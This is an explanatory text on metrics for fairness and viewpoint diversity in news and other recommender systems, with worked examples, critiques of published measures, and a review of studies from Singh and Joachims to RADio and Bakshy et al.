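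Both quantities are averages over the items in a group. The ratio of the two sides equals 1 when the rule holds. In the job example, the men get about 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women. On the news page, group B gets 0.81 times as much as group A. A variant of the rule replaces exposure with expected clicks, because clicks or purchases are closer to what a provider earns from. Singh and Joachims calculate expected clicks as exposure times relevance.

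A single ranking can hardly ever satisfy such a rule for individuals, because two equally relevant items can't both be first. Biega and colleagues solve this by adding up attention over many rankings. If $a_i^l$ is the attention that person or item $i$ gets in ranking $l$, and $r_i^l$ is its relevance there, a series of rankings is fair when, for every pair $i$ and $k$,

$$\frac{\sum_l a_i^l}{\sum_l r_i^l}=\frac{\sum_l a_k^l}{\sum_l r_k^l}$$

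Suppose two columnists are equally relevant every morning, but the app always lists the same one first. With the logarithmic weight, the first columnist receives 10 units of attention over ten mornings and the second receives 6.3. If they swap places on five of those mornings, each receives about 8.2.

Biega and colleagues measure how far a system is from this standard by converting attention and relevance to comparable scales, then adding up the absolute differences between each individual's two totals. They acknowledge that the sum doesn't depend on how the unfairness is spread. The same sum could mean that one columnist lost many readers or that fifty columnists each lost a few.

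### Why past clicks are a poor measure of merit

Nobody can observe relevance directly, so Biega and colleagues use the system's own prediction as the best available substitute and assume that it is proportional to true relevance. The rule depends heavily on that assumption, and recommender systems learn their predictions largely from clicks.

*Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) cites evidence that top-ranked documents get more clicks even when they aren't relevant to the search. Suppose two articles are equally relevant, and 10% of the readers who see either one click on it. The first is ranked at the top and seen by 600 readers, so it gets 60 clicks. The second is ranked tenth and seen by 50, so it gets 5. An engineer who measures relevance by raw clicks will conclude that the first article is twelve times as relevant and deserves twelve times the exposure,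 which it already has. The app would pass this fairness test because the unequal exposure that the test should detect also caused the difference in clicks.

Dividing clicks by looks removes this error, and Singh and Joachims point to learning methods that make such a correction. The correction can't help an article that the app has never shown, and it leaves users' prejudices in the data. Singh and Joachims note that the women's slightly lower scores in the job example could be due to 3% of employers being biased against women. If so, exposure in proportion to relevance would pass that bias on, though much less than sorting by relevance does.

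A relevance baseline is only as reliable as the evidence of relevance it uses. The news app could show articles to a sample of readers at random positions on the page, then ask whether each one was worth their time. Those readers would see a worse page for a while, but their answers would be better evidence of merit than the logs.

### Comparing items in pairs

A team at Google used a similar experiment to build a different kind of measure. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, start from pairs of items of which the user clicked one. Pairwise accuracy is the probability that the system had given the clicked item the higher score:

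$$\text{Pairwise accuracy}=P\big(\text{score}(i)>\text{score}(j)\mid\text{the user clicked }i\text{ and not }j\big)$$

One measure compares two groups of items using only pairs with a clicked item from one group and an unclicked item from the other. The system is fair by this measure if it ranks the clicked item higher equally often, whichever group that item comes from.

They use a small example to show why pairs from different groups need separate treatment. Each group has three items. In one ranking, the order is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1. In another, it is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. In both, the clicked item is above two of the other five, so the overall accuracy is 2 in 5. But A1 is above two of the three group B items in the first ranking, whereas B1 is below every group A item in the second. If the second pattern recurred, group B items would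 rank below group A items even when users preferred the group B items.

To collect data, the researchers changed a small percentage of users' recommendations. The system picked two candidates at random and showed them in random order in second and third place, so that position couldn't explain which one the user clicked. The researchers also compared only items that held users' interest equally after the click, because otherwise a group could have raised its score with misleading headlines.

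The method needs group labels only for the items in the experiment. This mattered because Beutel and colleagues knew the group of only a small percentage of items, and the group they were studying made up about 0.2% of the total. They also proved that a more familiar check, whether predictions are correct on average for each group, is not enough. A model that predicts the group's average chance of a click for every item passes this check, yet it ranks every item from the more popular group above every item from the other.

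Pairwise accuracy only covers items that reached the ranking stage, so a fishing paper that the app never picks as a candidate doesn't lower the score. It also measures how the app orders items that people click, rather than how much exposure they get. If few readers click on small publishers when they see them, the app could pass the test while giving those publishers almost no exposure.

### The gap between groups of users

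For claim 2, the engineers need a score for how well the app serves each reader. A common one is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which uses the same position weights as exposure:

$$\text{NDCG}(u)=\frac{\sum_j \text{rel}_u(j)\,v_j}{\text{the same sum for the best possible ranking}}$$

Here $\text{rel}_u(j)$ is the relevance to user $u$ of the item at rank $j$. If there is one article that a reader would want and the app puts it third, the score is 0.5. If the app leaves it out, the score is 0. The gap between two groups is the difference between their average scores:

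$$\text{Gap}=\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{u\in G_1}\text{NDCG}(u)-\frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{u\in G_2}\text{NDCG}(u)$$

With more than two groups, researchers need a measure of spread. One of the most common is the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. With the $n$ scores sorted from the smallest, $x_1$, to the largest, $x_n$, it is

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_{j}(2j-n-1)\,x_j}{n\sum_j x_j}$$

It is 0 when all the scores are equal and approaches 1 when one person out of many has everything.

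In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) tested whether such group scores also reveal unfairness to individuals. They had four language models recommend films, jobs and musical artists, both with and without information such as the user's age and gender. In one example, two groups of users had average NDCG scores of 0.546 and 0.471. The Gini index between the groups was 0.037, which looks almost perfectly fair, but between the individual users in those groups it was 0.446. Scores were less equal between individuals than between groups in all three datasets. Dividing users into smaller groups by combining age, gender and other traits narrowed this gap but did not close it.

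That example somewhat exaggerates the contrast. With two groups, this form of the index can't exceed 0.5, so 0.037 is on a shorter scale than 0.446, although doubling it still leaves a wide gap. Chance also affects the scores. Even the best music model made no successful suggestion in ten tries for about a third of listeners. They all scored 0, but some may just have been unlucky. A news app should score each reader over many pages before concluding that it is failing particular people.

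Rampisela and colleagues also checked whether group and individual measures ranked the eight systems in the same order of fairness. No individual measure reliably matched the ranking from any group measure. Individual scores were better at identifying the fairest system. In each of the three datasets, the system with the lowest Gini index across individuals also had the lowest across the combined groups. Three datasets are few, but the result could help a company without group labels.

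### Where group labels come from

Every group measure requires someone to decide who belongs to which group. Small publishers are easy to identify, because the company running the app can ask publishers how many journalists they employ. Race and gender are harder to determine, and Patro and colleagues note that laws and privacy concerns often keep companies from collecting such data.

The most direct way to learn which groups users belong to is to ask them. Many don't answer, and researchers tend to exclude them from the analysis, as Rampisela and colleagues did with users who hadn't given the details needed for grouping. The score then covers only those who answered. If people who fear discrimination are less likely to answer, the score leaves out many of the people it is meant to protect.

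Companies that can't ask often guess. In the United States, a standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed to study racial gaps in health care and which Meta has applied to housing advertisements. It combines two kinds of census data, the racial make-up of people with a given surname and where members of each racial group live. For a person with surname $s$ in neighbourhood $g$, the probability of belonging to group $r$ is

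$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}$$

The method first estimates the probability of each group from the surname, $P(r\mid s)$. It then multiplies each probability by $P(g\mid r)$, the fraction of that group that lives in the neighbourhood, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In an example with only two groups, 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. A person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its white population. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003, so the probability that this person is Black is 0.008 out of 0.011, or 73%. If the two neighbourhood figures were swapped, the probability would be 14%.

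The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It is least accurate for people who took a spouse's name or who live where few others of their group do. Because the result is a probability, engineers can either count this person as Black, the more likely group, or add 0.73 to the Black total and 0.27 to the white total. The second method avoids rounding, but it still can't detect differences in how a system treats Black and white people who share a surname and a street.

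Some companies use image classifiers to estimate gender or skin colour from a photograph. The estimates may differ from how people identify, and the method fails for accounts whose picture doesn't show a person. But the gender a viewer would perceive is arguably the right thing to count when the concern is that image search results for "CEO" give users a false impression.

Wrong labels usually make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose that on pages like the ten-article one, software gets one label in five wrong, at random and equally often for both groups. If group B's true share of exposure is 35%, its measured share will on average be 80% of its own exposure plus 20% of group A's, or 41%. A relevance target based on the same labels also rises, from 40% to 44%, so the measured shortfall drops from about 5 percentage points to 3.

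Errors that aren't random can do more damage. If the software swaps the group labels of the first and last articles on one such page, group B appears to have 51% of the exposure and the page seems balanced. Software that fails to recognise a group's most successful members will instead make a gap look wider than it is. Patro and colleagues warn that ranking people by such guesses can seriously harm vulnerable groups. At a minimum, the engineers should check the guesses against a sample of people who have stated their group and find out how the errors relate to rank.

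### Flaws in the measures themselves

The formula for a fairness measure can mislead even when the labels are right and everyone agrees on the baseline. Researchers have used more than 30 of these measures in recommender systems, and *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) summarises several years of work on their flaws.

Some measures can fail to give a score on ordinary data, for example when the formula requires dividing by zero. The ratio of two groups' exposure has no value if the group in the denominator got none, although that is the most unfair outcome possible. The version of the entropy measure that Rampisela and colleagues examined in their earlier study uses the logarithm of each item's share of the slots. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula fails if even one article gets no slots.

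Other measures have a range that no real system can fully cover. Suppose a measure runs from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) in theory, but a system can only score between 0.3 and 0.6. A score of 0.5 looks like the midpoint, but it is two-thirds of the way from the best achievable score to the worst.

The range of values the Gini index can reach depends on the size of the catalogue and of the page. If the news app has 100 articles and shows every reader the same 20, its Gini index is 0.8. This is the most unequal result possible with those numbers, even though the scale runs up to 1. Position weights can shrink the range much more. For two users who each see the same three items, Rampisela and colleagues calculated that the weighted Gini index always lies between 0.037 and 0.156. A score of 0.156 would therefore look excellent even though it is the worst possible in that case.

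One measure gives any set of recommendations a perfect score when there are fewer slots than items. It counts an item as satisfied if the item appears at least as often as it would under an equal division of the slots, rounded down to a whole number. With 2,000 slots and 3,000 articles, an equal division gives each article two-thirds of a slot, which rounds down to zero. Every article then counts as satisfied, including those that no reader saw.

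Even when a measure can reach both ends of its range, its scores may cluster near "fair" whatever the system does. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) describes two measures that researchers had applied to the same systems, both on a scale from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair). One gave scores between 0 and 0.04, and the other between 0.6 and 1. A company could therefore accurately report either a low or a high score for the same system. Rampisela found the same clustering in several measures that combine exposure with relevance.

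Averaging exposure ratios across rankings can also make equal treatment look unequal. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) considers two items, one from each group, that are each ranked first equally often. The difference between the groups' exposure averages 0, as it should, but the ratio averages about 1.11, which wrongly suggests that one group is ahead. Engineers who want a ratio can avoid this by adding up each group's exposure over all the rankings before dividing.

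Rampisela and colleagues repaired many of these flaws. Where a formula broke down, they redefined it to cover the missing case. Where the range was out of reach, they worked out the fairest and least fair scores that a system could get with that number of users, items and slots, and rescaled:

$$x'=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

In the example with a range from 0.3 to 0.6, the correction changes a score of 0.5 to 0.67. The app that shows everyone the same 20 articles gets a corrected Gini index of 1. For some measures, including the weighted Gini index in many cases, the correction isn't available because nobody has found a general formula for the minimum and maximum scores. The correction also fails when the page shows the entire catalogue and the measure ignores position, because every ranking gets the same score.

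Rescaling can't fix a measure that leaves out something important. Individual fairness usually means treating similar people similarly, but Rampisela found that most individual measures in this field ignore similarity and record only how much scores vary. She and her colleagues proposed a measure that gives differences in quality between two users more weight when the users are more alike. They also developed a way to give companies a single number for fairness and relevance together. They calculate the best combinations of the two that a dataset allows, then measure how far a system is from a chosen combination. Someone still has to choose that combination, because the calculation can't determine how much relevance to give up for a fairer ranking.

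## Measuring the diversity of topics and viewpoints

Neither exposure measures nor the most common diversity measures can test claim 4, which is about how often readers see an argument against their own side. Researchers designed the diversity measures for films, songs and shopping as well as news, so they record how varied a list is, regardless of what the variety is for.

### Four general measures

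Intra-list distance is the average distance between the items in a list. For a list of $n$ items,

$$\text{ILD}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\mathbf f_i,\mathbf f_j)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf f_i$ is a row of numbers that describes item $i$, for example by its topic or by how often each word appears in it. The cosine measures how similar two rows are. The distance is 0 for two items with the same description and 1 for two with nothing in common.

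Entropy measures how evenly a list is spread over categories. If $p(x)$ is the share of the list in category $x$,

$$H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is 0 bits when every item belongs to the same category. It reaches its maximum, $\log_2 k$, when the items are spread evenly over $k$ categories. The Gini index can also measure how evenly the items are spread, but a lower score means more diversity. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least one user, so it describes the whole system rather than one page.

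For example, a page might have 20 articles, four each on tax, schools, immigration, health care and the climate. The distance between two articles is 1 if their topics differ and 0 if they match. Of the 190 pairs, 160 differ, so the intra-list distance is 0.84, the highest possible for 20 articles on five topics. The entropy is 2.32 bits and the Gini index is 0, which are also the best possible scores. Yet all 20 articles could argue for the left. Coverage wouldn't reveal this either, because an app that sent every left-leaning article to left-leaning readers and every right-leaning article to right-leaning readers would have 100% coverage, even though nobody would see the other side.

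Engineers can apply the same formulas to political positions instead of topics, and this page would then score 0 for both distance and entropy. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports distances calculated both ways on three collections of news data. On the Microsoft News Dataset (MIND), random lists of 20 articles had an average distance of 0.861 by topic category but only 0.251 by the political parties mentioned. The second number is probably low because MIND has many articles about sport and lifestyle, which rarely name a party. On a German collection of articles about migration, random lists scored 0.489 by party, and there too the topic score was a poor guide to political variety.

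Distances based on words are even less informative. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) compared the full text of MIND articles and found that four neural recommenders all had an intra-list distance between 0.98 and 0.99. Two news articles rarely share much vocabulary, so almost any page looks diverse. Two opinion columns that make the same argument in different words also count as different.

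### Variety and enjoyment

Even a good measure of variety doesn't show whether variety benefits readers. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) modelled people choosing among items such as films, whose value they learn only by trying them. A viewer who tries one film also learns something about similar ones.

In a simple model, four items are arranged in a circle and a user expects the same value from each. She tries one and gets a value of 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from its two neighbours and 0.125 from the item opposite, so she tries a neighbour next. Choices like this narrow what people consume even without a recommender. People who dislike risk narrow their choices more, because the value of the opposite item is also less certain. A recommender that shows users how much an item is generally worth leads each of them to explore more widely, but also leads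 different users to the same items.

When Aridor and colleagues simulated these choices, more diverse consumption didn't always come with higher welfare. Someone who finds a favourite kind of film early may do well to stay with it. A film service could therefore raise its diversity score without making viewers any happier.

This model defines welfare as the value that users get from the items themselves. It doesn't include any benefit to society from readers knowing the other side's arguments, which is the usual reason for wanting diverse news. To measure that benefit, the engineers need some idea of what news is supposed to do for a democracy.

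### Four theories and five measures

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) bases its measures on four theories of democracy that Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam had applied to news recommenders.

Liberal theorists hold that citizens know best what they need, so outside key moments such as elections, a page of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if the reader wants it. Participatory theorists expect citizens to take an active part in public life, so everyone should hear about the important issues in a form they can follow. Deliberative theorists want citizens to weigh opposing arguments calmly and look for agreement. Critical theorists object that calm debate can hide inequality, and they want the news to give marginalised people a platform, even if the tone is angry.

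Vrijenhoek and colleagues derived five measures from these theories.

Calibration compares the articles on a page with the reader's history, by topic or by reading difficulty. Under liberal theory, both should match the reader's habits. Under participatory theory, the difficulty should still suit the reader, but the topics should go beyond what the reader usually picks.

Fragmentation measures how much the news events covered on readers' pages differ from one reader to another. Under participatory and deliberative theory, fragmentation should be low, since people can't discuss events that only some of them have heard of. Under liberal theory, high fragmentation is acceptable as the result of people specialising. Fragmentation is different from variety on a single page. For example, in the model by Aridor and colleagues, a recommender makes each user's choices more varied while making users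 more alike.

Activation compares the strength of emotion in the recommended articles with that in all the available articles. Strong emotion is desirable under critical theory because anger and hope can move people to act. A neutral tone is desirable under deliberative theory, and something in between under participatory theory.

Representation compares the positions on a page with a target mix, which depends on the theory used. Under participatory theory, each position gets space in proportion to how common it is. Under deliberative theory, all positions get equal space, and under critical theory, the rarest positions get the most.

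The alternative voices measure looks at who is speaking rather than what they say. It compares how often people from minority groups appear on the page with how often they appear in the available articles. A recommender that follows critical theory should show many more of them, and one that follows participatory theory somewhat more.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
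|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the reader's usual topics | Small | Large | – | – |
| Difference from the reader's usual difficulty | Small | Small | – | – |
| Difference between readers' pages | Large | Small | Small | – |
| Strength of emotion | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Space for each position | – | In proportion | Equal | Inverse |
| Minority voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A dash in the researchers' table means that the theory sets no target. Under liberal theory, the target for calibration is "high" in the 2020 table, meaning a close match, but "low" in the 2024 table, meaning a small difference. An engineer who took the target from one and the formula from the other would build a system that aims for a poor match.

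Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't consider any of the four theories better than the others and leave the choice to each media company. The news app's owners have so far avoided that choice. Claim 3, which protects what readers pick for themselves, is close to the liberal view. Claim 4 is closer to the deliberative one, because it shows opposing arguments to readers who didn't ask for them.

### Comparing two mixes of positions

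The 2020 measures had different scales (calibration ran from 0 to infinity, activation from −1 to 1), and only fragmentation took an article's place on the page into account. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) replaced all five formulas with one. Each measure became a comparison of the distribution on the page, $Q$, with the distribution in some baseline, $P$.

A common way to compare distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. But it gives a different answer if $P$ and $Q$ change places, and it is infinite if a position in $P$ is missing from $Q$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M=\frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

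$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=H(M)-\tfrac12 H(P)-\tfrac12 H(Q)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy. The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 bit when they have nothing in common.

Suppose that 60% of the app's available articles take the first of three positions on an issue, 30% the second and 10% the third. One reader's history is split 90%, 10% and 0%. The average of the two is 75%, 20% and 5%, which has an entropy of 0.992 bits. The entropy of the pool is 1.295 bits and that of the history is 0.469, so the divergence is 0.992 − 0.648 − 0.234, or about 0.11 bits. The table compares three possible pages for this reader, in bits. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

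| Page | Difference from the pool | Difference from the history | Difference from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the pool (60/30/10) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Copies the history (90/10/0) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Gives equal shares | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0 |

A page that copies the pool has no divergence from the pool and 0.11 bits of divergence from the history, and the values are reversed for a page that copies the history. Neither number shows which page is better. An editor who follows participatory theory would choose the first page, and one who follows deliberative theory would choose the third. A liberal editor would probably choose the second, although calibration in its original form covers topics and difficulty, not positions. Under critical theory, shares in inverse proportion to the pool would give the most common position about 11% of the page, the next 22% and the rarest 67%.

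Published RADio scores look larger than these because they are square roots of the divergence. The square root behaves like an ordinary distance, in that the distance between two mixes is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. A divergence of 0.11 bits therefore becomes a score of 0.33, which doesn't mean that a third of the page is wrong.

The framework also gives more weight to articles near the top of the page. If $R_i$ is the rank of article $i$, the weighted share of position $x$ is

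$$Q^*(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in x}1/R_i}{\sum_i 1/R_i}$$

Suppose a page of ten articles matches the pool exactly, with six articles for the first viewpoint, followed by three for the second and one for the third. After weighting by rank, the first viewpoint has 84% of the page, the second 13% and the third 3%, and the divergence from the pool rises from 0 to 0.05 bits. These weights fall much faster down the page than the logarithmic weights common in exposure measures.

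### What the divergence leaves out

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far a page is from the baseline but not in which direction. Suppose that 10% of the people who appear in the available articles belong to a minority. A page with no people from the minority has a divergence of about 0.05 bits, and so does a page where they make up 31% of the people. The 2020 version of alternative voices didn't have this problem. It divided the minority's share of the people on the page by its share in the available articles, then divided the result by the same ratio for the majority. This gives 0 for the first page and about 4 for the second.

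This matters most for critical theory, where the goal is large differences. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested six recommenders on MIND, random lists had the highest divergence on all the measures. Of the six, the random recommender therefore best met the table's target for giving marginalised people a platform, but the researchers rejected the conclusion that it was the best for this purpose.

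The formula also treats all positions as equally far apart. Replacing a left-wing party with a far-left one changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right one. The score doesn't reveal a skewed pool either. If the app's publishers rarely print a certain position, a page that omits it will still be close to the pool. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using an outside baseline in such cases, such as the output of competing news organisations or the parties' shares in government.

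Scores also depend on how finely the categories are divided. On the same recommendations, Vrijenhoek and colleagues found an average topic calibration divergence of around 0.6 with broad categories such as "sports" and around 0.8 with narrower ones such as "football", although the recommender was no worse at matching readers' interests. Including earlier pages lowered the divergence, partly because small categories had more chances to appear. Anyone making a claim about viewpoint diversity should therefore specify the categories and time span before calculating a score.

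### How to label a viewpoint

All of this assumes that each article has a label for its position. There are several ways to assign one, and they measure different things.

The easiest way to label an article's viewpoint is with an outlet score, which places each publisher on a scale from left to right and gives all its articles the same value. The owners' first target relied on this kind of label, so the system could meet it by recommending recipes. The engineers would have to read a sample of articles to find out how often the label is wrong about an individual article.

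Software can also look for the names of parties and politicians. Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, use party mentions as a stand-in for viewpoints. Editors can easily understand and check such a label, but an article that attacks a party counts the same as one that supports it, and an argument about rents that names no party doesn't count. Vrijenhoek and colleagues matched names in MIND articles to Wikidata, a public database, and acknowledge that they couldn't determine the quality of their labels because they had no correct answers to compare them with. They also counted a person as a minority voice if the software couldn't link the name to a Wikipedia page, an approach they call greatly oversimplified. It would include an unknown member of the majority and exclude a famous member of a minority.

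A frame is the angle from which an article tells its story, such as economics, crime or morality. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, used a classifier that chooses one of 15 frames for each article. It was right 67% of the time on test articles from the American collection it was trained on, but 53% of the time on 300 articles in Portuguese. It did especially badly on abstract frames such as morality, fairness and quality of life, which were among the labels it assigned most often. It put half of the Danish articles in the study under morality or fairness, and more than a quarter of the Brazilian ones under quality of life. Articles with the same frame can also take opposite positions. For example, an article arguing that immigrants pay more in tax than they cost and one arguing the opposite both have an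 economic frame.

A stance classifier comes closer to what claim 4 requires, because it classifies texts as for or against a particular proposal. But someone has to list the proposals first, and a classifier trained on arguments about a carbon tax may be of little use in a new dispute over school phones. According to van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025), there is no off-the-shelf tool for detecting viewpoints. People can label articles by hand, but this is slow and expensive at the scale recommenders need, and non-experts are likely to be inconsistent because the concept of a viewpoint is unclear.

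Language models are a more flexible option. In *Democratizing News Recommenders*, Hardy, Padó and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to pick out the political articles in MIND, then had the 2024 language model Llama 3.1 label each as left, centre, right or neutral. Earlier work with this method reported an F1 score of 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases the classifier finds. The reported scores for the study's other classifiers were 0.68 for frames and 0.93 for sentiment (whether the tone is positive or negative). Sentiment is therefore the easiest of the three to label, but it has the least to do with an article's position.

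Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but "left" and "right" would still mean different things in different countries, and an article that leans right overall could still agree with a left-leaning reader about trade. The classifiers in this study also saw only titles and abstracts, which may not reveal an article's conclusion.

As with group labels, random errors hide part of the problem. Suppose that all 20 articles on a page argue for the left, the pool is split evenly between left and right, and one label in four is wrong. On average, the software will count five of the 20 articles as right-leaning. The measured divergence from the pool then falls from 0.31 bits to 0.05, and the page would pass claim 4, which requires one article in five to argue against the reader's side. These numbers are illustrative, and real errors may be less evenly spread. Before relying on any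 of these labels, the engineers should have people read some of the pages that pass.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests show how much a diversity score depends on the formula and target. Heitz and colleagues set quotas for party mentions in a list of 20 articles: three articles on governing parties, three on opposition parties, three on both, three on other parties and eight that name no party. A list that meets these quotas exactly has an intra-list distance of 0.789 by party. On MIND, one method scored higher, at 0.842, but missed the quotas because it gave each of the five categories four articles.

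On data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, RADio's representation measure scored lists that missed the party quotas above lists that met them. Heitz and colleagues treated a larger divergence from the pool as better. Lists that met the quotas scored about 0.55. Another method scored 0.743, the best result in the test or close to it, although its lists had a distance of only 0.350 by party and were far from meeting the quotas. The representation score would have misled an editor who wanted the quotas met. The same study concludes that the method with the lowest score for alternative voices gave minorities the most exposure, but a low score shows only that minorities' share of the recommendations was close to their share of the pool.

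The targets can also conflict with the theory they come from. Li and colleagues describe their recommender as deliberative but also count a higher activation score as better. The table by Vrijenhoek and colleagues lists low activation as the target for deliberative theory. One reason for the conflict is that Li and colleagues wanted a range of emotions on the page, and the mix they chose differed from the pool's.

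Hardy and colleagues, who presented their work in June 2026, turned the table into numbers by replacing "low" with 0, "medium" with 0.5 and "high" with 1. They then scored each system by how close it came to these targets on average. The results for two of the methods make sense. One picked random articles from different clusters and scored 0.869 for deliberative theory and 0.760 for participatory theory. The other retrieved the articles most similar to a reader's average past choice and scored 0.365 for deliberative theory, the lowest of the methods they compared.

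But the method based on past choices also had the highest score for critical theory, at 0.570. Hardy and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that averaging a reader's history produces articles generic enough to challenge dominant narratives. A simpler explanation is that their target for critical theory is the largest possible difference from the pool, and a page that repeats one reader's narrow tastes differs greatly from the pool. Vrijenhoek and colleagues had warned against maximising the divergence in 2020, and recommended reversing the pool's proportions and keeping the page close to the result. This would reward a page for carrying rare positions rather than for being unusual.

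Studies that use the same measure on the same dataset can also disagree. Both RADio and the test by Heitz and colleagues include LSTUR, a neural news recommender, and both use MIND. These are their scores, with the random lists from each study for comparison:

| | Representation, LSTUR | Representation, random | Fragmentation, LSTUR | Fragmentation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vrijenhoek and colleagues | 0.126 | 0.258 | 0.905 | 0.944 |
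| Heitz and colleagues | 0.296 | 0.301 | 0.503 | 0.702 |

In the first study, LSTUR's lists were much closer to the pool's mix of parties than random lists were. In the second, there was almost no difference. The studies used different list lengths and drew articles from different pools, and only the first weighted articles by rank. So the news app can't use a published score as its limit, and can only compare its own scores with each other, using the same settings each time.

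How many new frames a recommender can show also depends on what readers have already seen. Dattawad and colleagues adjusted a recommender to favour frames that differed from those in each reader's history. Brazilian readers, who had already seen an average of 3.8 of the 15 frames, then got an average of 1.8 new ones. Danish readers, who had already seen 11.8, got only 0.2. A target such as "one new frame per page" would therefore be easy to meet for the Brazilian readers and nearly impossible for the Danish readers.

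### What public datasets leave out

Most of these tests use data that other researchers can download, which limits what they can measure. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek reviewed news recommendation research from 2022 to 2024 and found 171 papers that built and tested a recommender. The MIND dataset appeared in 98 of them (57%). The next most common news dataset, from the Norwegian newspaper Adresseavisen, appeared in 31.

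The MIND dataset covers six weeks of MSN News in the autumn of 2019. It records which articles people saw and which they clicked, which is enough to predict clicks. Promoting diversity takes more information. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek list what the theories require: the viewpoints, style and format of the articles, and enough about the readers to tell what would be new to them and whether the system serves some groups worse than others. They found that the four most-used public news datasets lack much of this information. Researchers can add labels with software, as the RADio team did, but the software's errors then become part of the data.

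These gaps also affect companies that have their own data. Ekstra Bladet trained its recommenders on its own readers' clicks, but it used algorithms that researchers had developed and compared on public datasets. If researchers can use those datasets only to test how well algorithms predict clicks, companies will borrow the algorithms that predict clicks best. Something similar happened with films, where the widely used MovieLens dataset contains ratings from 1 to 5 and much research went into predicting such ratings.

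Some datasets suit this purpose better, such as the Brazilian data that Dattawad and colleagues used. The media company Globo designed that collection for research on diversity in democratic terms and included a lot of political and economic news. But van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that no single new dataset would be enough, because the positions that matter differ between countries and change over time. They look to European law to give researchers lasting access to the data they need. They also accept that more data isn't always worth having, since detailed records of what marginalised groups read could threaten the privacy of the people diverse news is meant to serve.

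## Measuring selective exposure and the algorithm's share in it

Claim 3 is about a tilt that the software adds to a reader's page, so the engineers can test it only if they can separate the software's effect from the reader's own choices. A request to "reduce selective exposure" is ambiguous because either can limit how many opposing arguments he reads. If he reads few because of the publishers and people he follows, the app could suggest other publishers. If the system ranks such arguments low, the engineers can change the ranking. If he scrolls past them, there may be nothing in the software to fix.

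### Available, shown and clicked

Researchers try to separate these causes by counting how many opposing-view items are available (posted by the accounts a reader follows), shown on the reader's screen, and clicked.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader of the news app follows several publishers. Opposing-view articles make up 30% of the political articles from those publishers, 27% of the ones the app shows him and 20% of the ones he clicks. Ranking has cut the opposing-view share by 3 points out of 30, or a tenth, and the reader's clicks have cut it by 7 of the remaining 27, or about a quarter. The owners could therefore say that the reader narrows his news more than the app does.

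But the count could also start from the whole platform. If opposing-view articles are 45% of all the political articles in the app, the reader's list of publishers had already removed a third of them before the app ranked anything:

| Stage | Opposing-view share | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole platform | 45% | – |
| Publishers the reader follows | 30% | One third |
| Shown | 27% | One tenth |
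| Clicked | 20% | About a quarter |

The app's share of the loss depends on how he came to follow those publishers. If he found them all himself, his own choices account for 22 of the 25 points lost. If he accepted a list the app suggested when he signed up, the app accounts for 18 points and his clicks for 7.

The same loss can also be correctly reported as two different numbers. The opposing-view share fell by a tenth between the available and shown stages, but the agreeing share rose from 70% to 73%, so an available opposing article was 14% less likely to be shown than an available agreeing one.

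### Friends, feed and clicks on Facebook

The best-known study of this kind comes from inside Facebook. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) followed 10.1 million US users who gave their political leaning on their profiles. Between July 2014 and January 2015, friends shared political and other serious news with these users about 3.8 billion times. The links appeared on the users' screens 903 million times and drew 59 million clicks. The researchers scored each article by the average leaning of the people who shared it.

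| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing share of news from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Opposing share of news from friends | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction due to ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Reduction due to clicking | 6% | 17% |

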